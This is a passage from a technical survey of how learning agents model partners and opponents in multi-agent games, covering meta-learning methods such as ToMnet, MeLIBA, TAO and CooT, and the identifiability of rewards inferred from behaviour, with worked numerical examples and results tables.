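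The distance measure also ignores where the actions happen. A script that walks clockwise round the fruit grid and one that walks anticlockwise both go up, down, left and right equally often. If the ego agent moves at random while the designer collects the frequencies, the distance between the two scripts is close to zero, even though they go to different places and need different responses.

### No reward and no fixed axes

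The coordinates of an embedding usually have no meaning of their own. If we rotate every vector by the same angle and adjust the decoder to undo the rotation, the predictions stay the same, so training again from a different random start can produce different axes. A designer can read preferences directly from θ = (+0.9, −0.8), but can't interpret an embedding of (0.9, −0.8) without knowing which agents lie nearby. Labels can help with interpretation, but someone must first decide which property matters and measure it. Wang and colleagues sorted poker policies into five levels of aggression, and a classifier using the trajectory embeddings picked the right level 80% of the time on Kuhn and 56% on Leduc.

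An embedding also contains no reward function. Partners with θ = (+1, +0.5) and (+1, −1) need different help but behave so similarly that their embeddings may be almost the same. This pair is also hard to distinguish by reward estimation, but that method represents the value of the second fruit explicitly, and a Bayesian version can show that the value is still uncertain. An ego agent can still learn for which embeddings it should collect the second fruit, provided that the designers can measure the reward during its training.

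## Training a network to do the inference

A policy embedding summarises how a partner behaves, but the ego agent still has to judge how much it can infer from a few moves and decide how to act while it is unsure. In principle, it can do both using Bayes' rule over explicit types, but the exact calculations are intractable in all but the smallest games.

In meta-learning, the designer trains a network before deployment on many games with different partners, who can be of any kind, as in a policy pool. The network's input is only the moves so far, and training adjusts its weights whenever its predictions or actions turn out badly. It gradually learns what to infer from a new partner's first few moves. After deployment, each turn takes a single pass through the network.

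### A belief, a memory or a starting point

Suppose half of all partners step towards the first fruit 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time. The ego agent sees one step towards the first fruit and has to predict the next. By Bayes' rule, there is now an 80% chance that the partner belongs to the first group, so the next step will be towards the first fruit with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

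A network can learn to output the belief itself, here the 80%, and pass it to a separate policy. The designer can then check whether the belief is sensible.

A memory-based policy has no such output. At each turn, a recurrent network takes in the latest state, action and reward, updates its memory, which is a set of numbers, and chooses an action. The best-known system of this kind is RL², which learns from reward alone. To play well, it has to store something equivalent to the 80% in its memory, but it isn't explicitly trained to do so. A policy trained to respond to a whole population often ends up as "a static generalist policy rather than an adaptive one", according to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

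Model-agnostic meta-learning instead looks for starting weights w from which a few ordinary training steps are enough. It minimises

Σ L_late(w − η · ∇L_early(w)), summed over the training partners.

Here L_early is the network's error on a partner's first few moves, ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights, η is the step size, and L_late is the error on later moves. In the example, suppose the network has a single weight x and predicts the first fruit with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Starting from x = 0, one observed step towards the first fruit gives a slope of magnitude 0.5. A step size of 1.5 moves x to 0.75, and the prediction becomes 68%, which is the Bayesian answer. In a real network, a few gradient steps approximate the Bayesian answer more crudely. The ego agent also needs an error it can measure after deployment, such as its error in predicting its partner's moves. An assistant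 that never sees its reward can't use this method to improve its own actions directly.

### Learning to predict new agents

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for people's ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to model simple artificial agents in a similar way. It has three parts:

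- The *character net* turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors together, which gives a summary of the agent's lasting traits.
- The *mental-state net* reads the current episode so far, along with the character summary, and produces a second summary of the agent's present state of mind.
- The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the current state. It predicts the agent's next action, the objects it will collect by the end of the episode, and how often it will visit each cell.

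The simplest agents had a fixed probability for each of five actions, wherever they were. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. If an agent has taken some action k times in n observations, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of

(k + α) / (n + 5α)

of taking that action next. After a single observation, this is 96% in a population with α = 0.01, where most agents nearly always do the same thing, and 25% in one with α = 3. Each ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents from one population and learned to approximate the Bayesian answer for that population. One that trained on both kinds of population also learned to infer which kind an agent came from.

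The next agents each preferred one of four objects in a maze and planned their routes perfectly. ToMnet was not given their rewards, but its character summaries grouped them by preferred object. Rabinowitz and colleagues then heavily penalised movement for one agent in five, so these agents usually took the nearest object. When an observed agent had walked a long way to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go to the same object from anywhere in a new maze. When the agent had only taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again.

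A harder test used 120 neural-network agents for training and 120 for testing. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The table gives the average prediction penalty on the test agents, where lower is better.

| Parts of ToMnet | Next action | Objects collected | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
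| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

For the next action, a penalty of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the action the agent took, and 0.73 corresponds to 48%. Giving ToMnet another agent's character summary raised the penalty to 1.69, which is worse than random guessing. The full network did almost as well on the test agents as on the training agents, where its penalty was 0.72. But the test agents, though new, were of the same kinds as the training agents. They came from 30 separately trained networks, each used four times with the objects' roles swapped.

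ToMnet also learned to predict how agents act on false beliefs. In some episodes, the objects changed places when an agent reached an intermediate goal. An agent that couldn't see the swap headed back to where it had last seen its preferred object. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, but it still predicted this mistake, even when its own training had included no swaps.

However, ToMnet only observes agents that are each alone in a maze, and its predictions don't affect what happens next. The experiments therefore don't show how an ego agent should respond to a partner, or how it could act to learn more about one. Rabinowitz and colleagues described putting ToMnet inside an acting agent as an important next step, and *ToMCAT* (2025) does this for agents that work in teams. ToMCAT averages the episode vectors instead of adding them, so the summary's magnitude no longer grows with the number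 of episodes.

### Joining the belief to the state

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) adopts ToMnet's split between character and mental state for an agent that has to act. Its system, MeLIBA (Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents), aims for the Bayes-optimal policy, which gets the highest average reward over partners drawn from the prior, including the reward it collects while still finding out who its partner is.

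Write B for the ego agent's belief. The theory behind MeLIBA treats the pair (s, B) as the state of a larger game. When the ego agent takes action a, the next position s′ has probability

Σ B(k) · Tₖ(s′ | s, a), summed over the possible partners k,

where Tₖ gives the transitions with partner k. The belief then changes to whatever Bayes' rule gives after the observed moves. The larger game has no unknown partner in it, only known probabilities, so its best policy π(a | s, B) is an ordinary best policy, and it is Bayes-optimal in the original game.

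Such a policy acts to gain information, as an agent does when it plans ahead with a policy pool. For example, it waits a turn to see which way its partner goes if the expected gain from a more certain belief is larger than the loss from the delay.

The larger game has infinitely many states because probabilities vary continuously, so MeLIBA uses networks to approximate both the belief and the policy. It describes each partner by permanent hidden variables m, which stay the same throughout a game, and temporary hidden variables mₜ, which can change on every turn. For example, if a partner cooperates only after receiving help twice, that rule belongs in m, and the number of times it has been helped so far belongs in mₜ.

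An encoder reads the history and outputs a mean and a variance for every variable, which together define the belief qₜ. At each turn t, training maximises

average of log P(later moves | m, mₜ), for m and mₜ drawn from qₜ, minus KL(qₜ; qₜ₋₁).

The first term rewards beliefs that predict everything the partner does in the rest of the game, which is available during training because the games are recorded. The decoder that makes these predictions is recurrent because mₜ will keep changing. The second term penalises any change from the previous turn's belief, so each posterior serves as the next prior, as in Bayes' rule. Papoudakis and Albrecht's variational method instead penalised departures from the same fixed prior throughout. Zintgraf and colleagues gave the second term a weight of only 0.05, so MeLIBA's beliefs can change faster than the formula suggests.

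The policy takes the state and all the means and variances as inputs and learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward doesn't affect the encoder. This saved computation, and it let Zintgraf and colleagues test whether predicting a partner's actions is enough to learn a useful belief.

Papoudakis and Albrecht's policy, by contrast, received one vector drawn at random from the belief. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, an ego agent that responds to a random draw plays the bold response 60% of the time and earns about 3.0 on average. An agent that uses the whole belief can always play the cautious response and earn 4. An agent that treats each draw as correct also has no reason to give up reward for another observation.

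### MeLIBA in two games

In the Game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point, and if neither does, each loses 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 8. The ego agent played 13 rounds against one of three scripts, which swerve only after the ego agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively.

The Bayes-optimal plan is to swerve until the opponent does too, which reveals its script. From then on, the ego agent swerves just enough times to make the opponent swerve, and goes straight in the round when it does. If the opponent follows the once-in-a-row script and opens by going straight, this plan earns 0, 1 and 8 in the first three rounds, then alternates between 0 and 8, for a total of 49. Going straight in the second round would earn 8 instead of 1 against this script, but against the other two it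 would cause a crash and reset their count. The ego agent therefore gives up 7 points in that round to find out which opponent it has.

MeLIBA learned this plan with one permanent variable, which separated the three scripts, and one temporary variable, which counted swerves. RL² also learned it, using a memory of 128 numbers. A version of MeLIBA with only permanent variables did worse because it couldn't represent a count. Papoudakis and Albrecht's method did worse still. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the random draws destabilised training when the vector was so small. If so, that method's result is weaker evidence that the policy needs the belief's uncertainty as an input.

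The other game, Treasure Hunt, lasted 100 steps on a ten-by-ten grid. Two agents collected coins and took them to the bank of the matching colour. Two of the possible partners stuck to one colour and a third alternated, so the ego agent did best by collecting the coins its partner wasn't after.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the belief | 10.2 |
| MeLIBA | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA, permanent variables only | 10.0 |
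| RL² | 7.7 |
| One fixed policy for all partners | 1.3 |

Learning to predict the partner's actions clearly helped. A simple classifier could identify the partner accurately from MeLIBA's variables, but only to some extent from RL²'s memory. MeLIBA also trained in about 5 hours, compared with 12 for RL². But a random draw from the belief worked as well as the full belief, perhaps because a partner's favourite colour soon becomes obvious and leaves little uncertainty to plan for. Both games used the same three scripts for training and testing. The encoder also received the ego agent's rewards during play, which an assistant like that of Ghosh and colleagues wouldn't have.

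### Learning responses from recorded games

MeLIBA has to practise in live games, and a designer may have only recordings. Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, address this case with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. A transformer reads a long sequence, called its context, and can respond differently to different contexts while its weights stay fixed. Their system, Transformer Against Opponents (TAO), works in three stages:

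1. An encoder learns to embed opponents' trajectories. Like Grover and colleagues' hybrid method, it trains both to imitate opponents and to tell them apart.
2. A second transformer receives fragments of an opponent's play and learns to reproduce the actions of a near-best response to that opponent.
3. In deployment, the weights stay fixed, and the context holds the opponent's most recent episodes.

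Jing and colleagues prove that TAO is equivalent to *posterior sampling*, which means drawing an opponent from the current belief and playing the best response to that opponent. *Learning How to Infer Partial MDPs for In-Context Adaptation and Exploration* (2023) uses the same idea with a single agent. The transformer's predictions replace the prior when the context is empty and the posterior after some observations.

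The example of types A, B and C shows why. Suppose 60% of the training examples with a certain context come from games against A, where the recorded response is bold. A network that has learned the data perfectly will then play boldly with probability 60%, which is also how often posterior sampling would draw A. The proof assumes that the network matches the training data in this way and that the choice of opponent observations in the data doesn't depend on the opponent's policy.

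The equivalence also means that TAO shares the limitations of posterior sampling, which earns 3.0 in the example, while the cautious response earns 4. Posterior sampling learns about opponents as a by-product of trying different responses, and doesn't choose moves for the information they would provide. Jing and colleagues' guarantee that TAO will recognise the opponent holds only if that opponent is in the training set.

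They tested it in simulated football and a three-player chase, against five opponents from the training data and three new ones. The opponent changed every 50 episodes without warning. The table shows average returns for one way of dividing the opponents. LIAM is the method that learned to reconstruct what the other agent sees and does, and Prompt-DT is a transformer that receives only the ego agent's trajectories.

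| Method | Football, familiar | Football, new | Chase, familiar | Chase, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| TAO without stage 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 69.3 | 81.5 |
| LIAM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 83.6 | 60.5 |
| MeLIBA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 72.4 | 48.5 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.48 | 0.36 | 66.9 | −10.1 |

TAO's lead was largest against new opponents in the chase. The new and familiar opponents differed in strength, so TAO's higher scores against the new ones don't mean that it played better against them. TAO also came first against new opponents in both games when Jing and colleagues divided the opponents differently. However, they had to rebuild the other methods to learn from recordings, so the table doesn't show how MeLIBA would do with live practice.

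TAO also uses more information than an ego agent usually has. Its context includes the opponent's observations and, in the experiments, the opponent's rewards, although the proofs don't require the rewards. Wallace and colleagues built *TransAM* partly to avoid relying on other agents' trajectories. A follow-up to TAO, *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024), adds a search through possible moves during play, because existing methods often generalise poorly to unknown opponents.

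### Partners with hidden rewards

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang et al., 2026) trains a transformer, the Coordination Transformer, to cooperate with partners whose rewards it never sees. Each partner's reward is a weighted sum of events in the game, such as picking up a dish, so the weights are reward parameters like θ. The researchers train a best response to each partner. The transformer receives five recorded episodes with that partner and a separate situation from the game, and learns to predict what the best response would do in that situation, without estimating the weights. Because the situation doesn't continue the recording, the transformer can't succeed just by copying the latest moves.

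CooT trained on 36 partners for each task. In five Overcooked kitchens, it then played 50 episodes with each of 10 to 15 unseen partners, starting with an empty context. Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) is a single memory-based policy trained by reinforcement learning with partners from the same population. PACE estimates which training partner a new partner resembles.

| Method | Average of five kitchens | Ring kitchen with several recipes | Bothway kitchen |
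|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 68.8 | 46.0 | 101.9 |
| HSP with further training during play | 56.3 | 29.2 | 55.8 |
| HSP | 56.2 | 29.4 | 55.0 |
| Imitation with memory | 52.9 | 22.0 | 93.6 |
| Imitation without memory | 50.8 | 9.0 | 99.0 |
| PACE | 36.0 | 4.4 | 14.9 |

About three-quarters of CooT's average advantage over HSP comes from the Bothway kitchen. There, a policy that imitated the best responses and ignored the partner's past did almost as well as CooT, so most of that advantage can't be due to adaptation. The kitchen with several recipes is better evidence of adaptation, because imitation without memory scored 9.0 there and CooT scored 46.0. CooT's returns also rose over roughly the first 15 episodes with a new partner, while the other methods improved little or inconsistently.

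Fifty episodes of ordinary gradient fine-tuning during play barely improved HSP. This result doesn't test model-agnostic meta-learning, because HSP's starting weights were not chosen to make fine-tuning fast.

In an experiment with 36 people, which used one kitchen, CooT averaged 63.5 points against 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of the participants preferred it to the other three agents. This is encouraging, because all its training partners were artificial. The partners in the main tests were less of a challenge, because the researchers created them the same way as the training partners, by varying the hidden reward.

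### From behaviour straight to a reward

A network can also learn to infer the reward itself. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, start with a dataset of tasks for which they know both the reward and how someone behaved. An encoder f turns a set of trajectories into a vector, and a second network g uses the vector to predict the reward in any state s. Training minimises the average of

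[g(s, f(trajectories)) − R(s)]²,

where R(s) is the true reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how rewards relate to behaviour, such as noisy optimality, and can go badly wrong if the assumption is false. Earlier work on meta-inverse reinforcement learning used many tasks to speed up inference, but still relied on such an assumption. Supervised reward inference learns the relationship from data. The behaviour can be clumsy, systematically mistaken or only a gesture, as long as people behave the same way in training and after deployment.

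Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted reward approaches the average reward under the Bayesian posterior. This is because the average minimises the squared error. Suppose a partner's moves fit θ = (+1, +0.5) and θ = (+1, −1) equally well, and both were equally common in training. The network then predicts a reward of −0.25 for the second fruit, so the ego agent leaves it alone. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the best policy for the average reward is also the best on average over the two possibilities.

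That argument applies when the ego agent watches first and then acts alone. In the fruit grid, the ego agent would also have to predict where its partner goes, and the average of two rewards may not predict the movements of a partner with either reward. Like Ghosh and colleagues' single estimate of θ, the average doesn't show how uncertain the inference is.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 states labelled with rewards. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed reaching towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods made no progress. In another test, the demonstrator circled around the wrong position. Policies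 trained on the inferred rewards then scored 78% on the same task and 93% on a simpler reaching task.

But the method needs a lot of labelled data. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the scores in the second test fell to 2% and 50%. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong states, and the robot's policy exploited the error. All the demonstrations came from programs with known rewards. To train an assistant for people, designers would need examples of people pursuing goals the designers already know.

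### The training population as the prior

All these systems learn to do well on average over the agents in their training population. Many of those agents could have produced the same short history, so the network's best output is a compromise between them, weighted by how often each one produces that history in training. Bayes' rule gives the same weights if the prior is each agent's share of the training population.

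Suppose the ego agent meets one of the partners who step towards the first fruit 80% or 20% of the time, and sees it take one step towards the second fruit. If both groups were equally common in training, the network learns to predict a 32% probability that the next step is towards the first fruit. If 90% of the training partners belonged to the 80% group, it learns to predict 62%.

The population has this effect whatever the network outputs. It determines what ToMnet and MeLIBA predict before the first move, and how a memory-based policy starts the game. In model-agnostic meta-learning it determines the starting weights, whose prediction in this example would move from 50% to 74%. In TAO and CooT it determines how often the network plays each response, and in supervised reward inference, the average reward.

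In experiments with random agents, ToMnets predicted agents from their own training population better than agents from other populations, as expected. For example, a network trained on the nearly deterministic agents assigns a 96% probability to an action recurring after seeing it once. For an agent from the more random population, the correct probability is 25%.

The variety of agents used in training also matters. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of CooT's training partners from 36 to 12, its performance fell by 24%. In *MAGE* (2026), which applies meta-learning to language models, training against an even mix of search programs and simpler opponents led to a 67% success rate at noughts and crosses, compared with 58% for a mix skewed towards simpler opponents.

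Changing the prior in a trained network usually means training again, whereas with a policy pool the designer can edit a few numbers. The training population may also reflect which partners were easy to produce more than which ones the designer expects the agent to meet. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that methods of this kind need a model of the partner population, recorded demonstrations, or the partners' policies in advance. Zintgraf and colleagues wrote their training partners by hand, and their poster on MeLIBA lists generating them automatically as future work.

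In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained and tested sequence models with different kinds of partners. They trained the models on games with 80 partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, then tested them with hand-written scripts in a newer version of Overcooked. One model was the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on which CooT is based. In familiar kitchens, the three methods had average returns of 7.4 to 8.3, while random play scored 7.4. In new kitchens, random play scored 8.0, higher than all three methods. Returns stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner, so the models were hardly adapting.

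Larger models, longer contexts and direct access to the partner's actions didn't solve the problem. The models also failed with new partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, so the mismatch between populations can't be the whole explanation. The newer game is also harder than the original Overcooked, because each agent sees only a small area around itself instead of the whole kitchen, and the recipe changes after every delivery.

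## Whether the reward must be known or predicted behaviour is enough

Most systems that use policy pools, embeddings or meta-learning never infer the other agent's reward. The argument for omitting this step is that another agent affects the world only through its actions. If two partners choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every state, the ego agent faces the same transitions with both. If the ego agent's own reward is also the same, its best response is the same too.

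Supporters of reward estimation have two replies. The first is that behaviour depends on circumstances. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to their past decisions can't predict the effects of a new policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) applies this argument to agents in general. To predict what an agent will do in a changed environment, an observer may need to know the agent's actual rewards, not just rewards that fit its past behaviour.

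The second reply is that a helper has to know what would help. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids this requirement by training an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, their influence over what happens later. The assistant receives more reward when the person's actions have more effect on which states follow. This suits an assistant that removes obstacles for someone. In the fruit grid, though, it would give the ego agent a reason to stay out of its partner's path but no reason to collect one fruit and leave the other.

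*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) provides a test that can settle this question in particular cases. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data would show if R were the true reward, and let g(R) be what the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as a policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. When g(R) is a policy, ambiguity between rewards that fit the data equally well therefore matters only if those rewards lead to different actions.

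### Liking both fruits or disliking both

In the one-step fruit game, the other agent's choices depend only on the difference θ₁ − θ₂. That difference is 0.85 for both θ = (0.9, 0.05) and θ = (−0.05, −0.9), so agents with these parameters both pick the first fruit 70% of the time, and observing more choices will not tell them apart. The first agent likes both fruits, while the second dislikes both and usually picks the one it dislikes less. A helper that brings one fruit of each kind adds 0.95 points for the first agent and takes away 0.95 for the second.

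The limits on θ narrow the possible values a little. Each value lies between −1 and +1, so a difference of 0.85 means that the first fruit is worth between −0.15 and +1, and the second between −1 and +0.15. If all these possibilities are equally likely, the averages are +0.425 and −0.425, and the helper should bring only the first fruit. But this conclusion depends on the prior, and watching more of the same choices can't correct the prior if it is wrong.

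The two values of θ differ by a constant, 0.95 for each fruit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard such differences as superficial because the agent gets the constant whatever it does. The difference is superficial if we only want to predict the agent and it always has to be in one of the listed states, but it matters for a helper that has an option outside the list, such as bringing no fruit.

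A third option, walking away for a reward of 0, makes it possible to tell the agent that likes both fruits from the one that dislikes both. The first walks away 22% of the time and the second 42%. Observing about 50 choices would typically be enough to move the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favour of the correct agent. The full fruit grid already has this option, because 23 of its 25 cells are empty.

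The helper could also ask, "Would you rather have the first fruit or nothing?" Skalse and colleagues prove that answers to enough questions of this kind determine the reward for every possible event, provided that people's rate of mistakes depends in a known way on how close the options are in value. Perfectly accurate answers would show only which option is better, not by how much. Similarly, an agent that never makes mistakes picks the first fruit whether it prefers that fruit by 0.85 or by 0.01.

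### How strong a preference is

The calculation above assumes that we know how noisy the agent is. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's model, the agent's reliability η multiplies the value of every action, and we may not know η. If the agent takes the first fruit over nothing 57% of the time, then η · θ₁ = 0.3, so the fruit is worth 0.3 if η = 1 and 0.9 if η = 1/3. The observed moves determine only the product, so separate estimates of η and θ₁ depend on the prior.

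This matters when the helper has to weigh a fruit's value against a penalty in fixed units, but not when it is predicting the agent's choices or deciding which of two fruits to bring. If each delivery loses 0.5 points, the helper should deliver a fruit worth 0.9 but not one worth 0.3.

A choice between the fruit and something of known value can separate the two cases. If the alternative is a token worth 0.5, the agent will take the fruit 45% of the time if η = 1 and 53% if η = 1/3. These rates are so close that the observer would need more than 300 choices to be reasonably sure which case is true, so asking may be quicker. Answers to questions about gambles show how large one preference is compared with another, but not the absolute size of either. The relative size is enough if the cost of delivery is one of the things the person compares.

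### Rewards that cancel out

*Potential-based reward shaping* changes an agent's rewards without changing its optimal policies. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R with

R(s, b, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 1 in one cell of the grid and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The agent gains 0.99 for entering that cell, loses 1 for leaving it, and loses 0.01 for each turn it stays. If it enters and leaves on the next turn, the discounted total is 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. If it enters and stays forever, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …), which is also 0. The extra rewards cancel out whichever route the agent takes. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment.

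Designers often use shaping deliberately, to make learning easier, but for an observer it is a source of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that, for any numbers v(s), the reward

log μ(b | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, b) · v(s′), summed over s′,

produces exactly the noisily optimal policy μ. An agent alone on the fruit grid has 25 cells and five actions, so a full table of rewards has 125 entries. The policy supplies only 100 independent probabilities, because the five in each cell must add up to 1. This leaves 25 numbers undetermined, one for each cell. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that an observer needs either a convention that fixes the potential or a restriction on the form of the reward. Ghosh and colleagues' two parameters are a restriction of this kind, since they leave no room for a reward for entering an empty cell.

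Reward parameters that behaviour leaves undetermined can cause wrong predictions when the environment changes. For example, an agent in a corridor chooses between a left door to room X and a right door to room Y. It doesn't care which room it enters, so it picks each door half the time. An observer could explain this equally well by a reward of 0.99 for choosing the left door and a penalty of 1 for leaving room X. If someone then swaps the rooms, the agent still picks each door half the time. But under the observer's reward, the left door still earns the bonus and the right door now leads to the room with the penalty, so the observer predicts that the agent will go left 88% of the time.

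The prediction would still have been correct if the observer had attached the bonus to entering room X instead of to choosing the left door. But rewards for arriving somewhere are ambiguous too. Suppose an action leads to cell A 80% of the time and to cell B otherwise. A reward of 1 for reaching A has the same average, 0.8, as a reward of 4 for reaching B. If the floor becomes more slippery and the action leads to each cell half the time, the averages become 0.5 and 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, the average reward of any action whose results have changed could be anything. So a reward learned in one environment doesn't necessarily carry over to another, even if it explains the agent's behaviour perfectly.

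Observing the agent after the swap rules out the reward with the bonus and the penalty, because the agent still goes left half the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observations from two sufficiently different environments, or of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions. Good predictions require less, because some sets of environments guarantee that a reward will transfer even if they don't fully determine it, as the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

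Amin and Singh let the observer choose the agent's environments. If the observer can set any dynamics, a few experiments are enough to determine the reward function except for its additive constant and scale. If it has only a limited set of environments, choosing the most informative one each time is close to optimal. An assistant usually can't change its user's surroundings, but it can learn a lot when they happen to change.

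### Why poor estimates still worked in the fruit grid

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, some estimates of θ stayed far from the true values, mainly because different parameters gave the partner equivalent policies. Once an estimate produces the right policy, the partner's behaviour provides no evidence for changing it.

The researchers noticed that even a badly wrong θ often implied nearly the right policy, so the ego agent could still predict where its partner would go. Their bound on the ego agent's loss shows why such a mistake may do limited harm. If the implied policy is identical to the partner's, the term for mispredicted moves disappears. With the constants used earlier and an error of 0.1, this cuts the bound from 2,246 to 10, out of a possible return of 100. But an error of 0.5 would still allow a loss of 50.

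This remaining loss comes from pursuing the wrong reward, and it is the loss that matters to a partner who needs help. For example, an ego agent that mistakes (+1, +0.5) for (+1, −1) will leave good fruit uncollected. We learn little about this mistake from the baselines, because two of the three avoided both fruits anyway. The experiment also had no ego agent that knew its partner's policy but not its partner's reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowing each.

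### If the model of the agent is slightly wrong

All these ties can occur even when the observer's model of decision-making is correct, and a wrong model adds another error. An observer who assumes that η = 1 when it is 0.9 will underestimate every preference by 10%, which is usually tolerable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) investigate whether small errors in the model always have such small effects in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

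In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model, measured by KL divergence in every state. Each observed action is also the one this person was most likely to take. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two sets of parameters. The construction gives the person, for certain rewards, a strong attraction to a tiny range of actions around each observed one. These ranges are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence, but they contain all the data. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that were observed.

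Under a further condition, the average squared error in the parameters is at most

(2/c) · average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies.

The condition is that the log probability of each action curves downwards as the parameters change, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises must not become more likely again later. If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.2. Hong and colleagues think the condition is natural for many policies, though they give a simple navigation problem where it fails. It also fails in the one-step fruit game, because raising θ₁ and θ₂ together leaves every probability unchanged, so c = 0. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded such ties by assuming that the data determine a single θ.

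They also bound the divergence for particular biases, including short-sightedness. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's is 0.98, the bound is 500, which is too loose to be useful.

The experiments are more encouraging. In three grids, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant one whose value the observer had to infer. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, small differences between the true and assumed policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

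Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Its estimate steadily improved as Hong and colleagues shifted the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards an imitation of the human players. This is good evidence that better models of people lead to better estimates, although each test involved only one unknown number.

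However, Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward parameters, not how well a policy based on the inferred reward would perform in a new environment. They explain that some environments greatly magnify small disagreements about rewards, so no one can give a general bound on performance without knowing the new environment. Performance in new environments is one of the main reasons for inferring a reward. An ego agent that learns its partner's action probabilities directly needs no theory of how rewards produce them, so in a familiar environment it avoids the errors that a wrong theory would cause.

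### Telling altruism from self-interest

Inferring rewards gets harder when several agents respond to one another, because many combinations of rewards can explain the same equilibrium. *DIML* (2026) calls this ambiguity a central theme in the research. *MA-UITD* (2026) aims only to find rewards compatible with the agents' behaviour, meaning rewards that make the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do.

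Altruism is one reason that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent picks a fruit to share with a companion, and picks the first kind 70% of the time. It might prefer that fruit by 0.85 and care nothing for its companion. Or it might be indifferent between the fruits and have an altruism level of 0.85, with a companion who prefers the first fruit by 1. We can tell which by pairing the agent with someone who prefers the second fruit by 1. A selfish agent will still pick the first fruit 70% of the time, while an altruistic one will pick it only 30% of the time.

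In practice, the observer doesn't know what the companions want either, and the companions' choices also depend on their own altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can infer every agent's intrinsic rewards and altruism level by watching several groups. With only one group, shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards undetermined even if the observer knows everyone's altruism level. A second group helps in the same way as a second environment, because new companions act differently and so change the transitions that the agent faces. If every agent appears in two groups with sufficiently different transitions, the observer can determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. In two-player games, this can take as few as three agents, observed in all three pairs.

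The proof assumes that the agents are in equilibrium, that they know one another's preferences, that each is equally altruistic towards everyone, and that the observer knows how noisy they are. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is hard to check in practice whether the groups differ enough.

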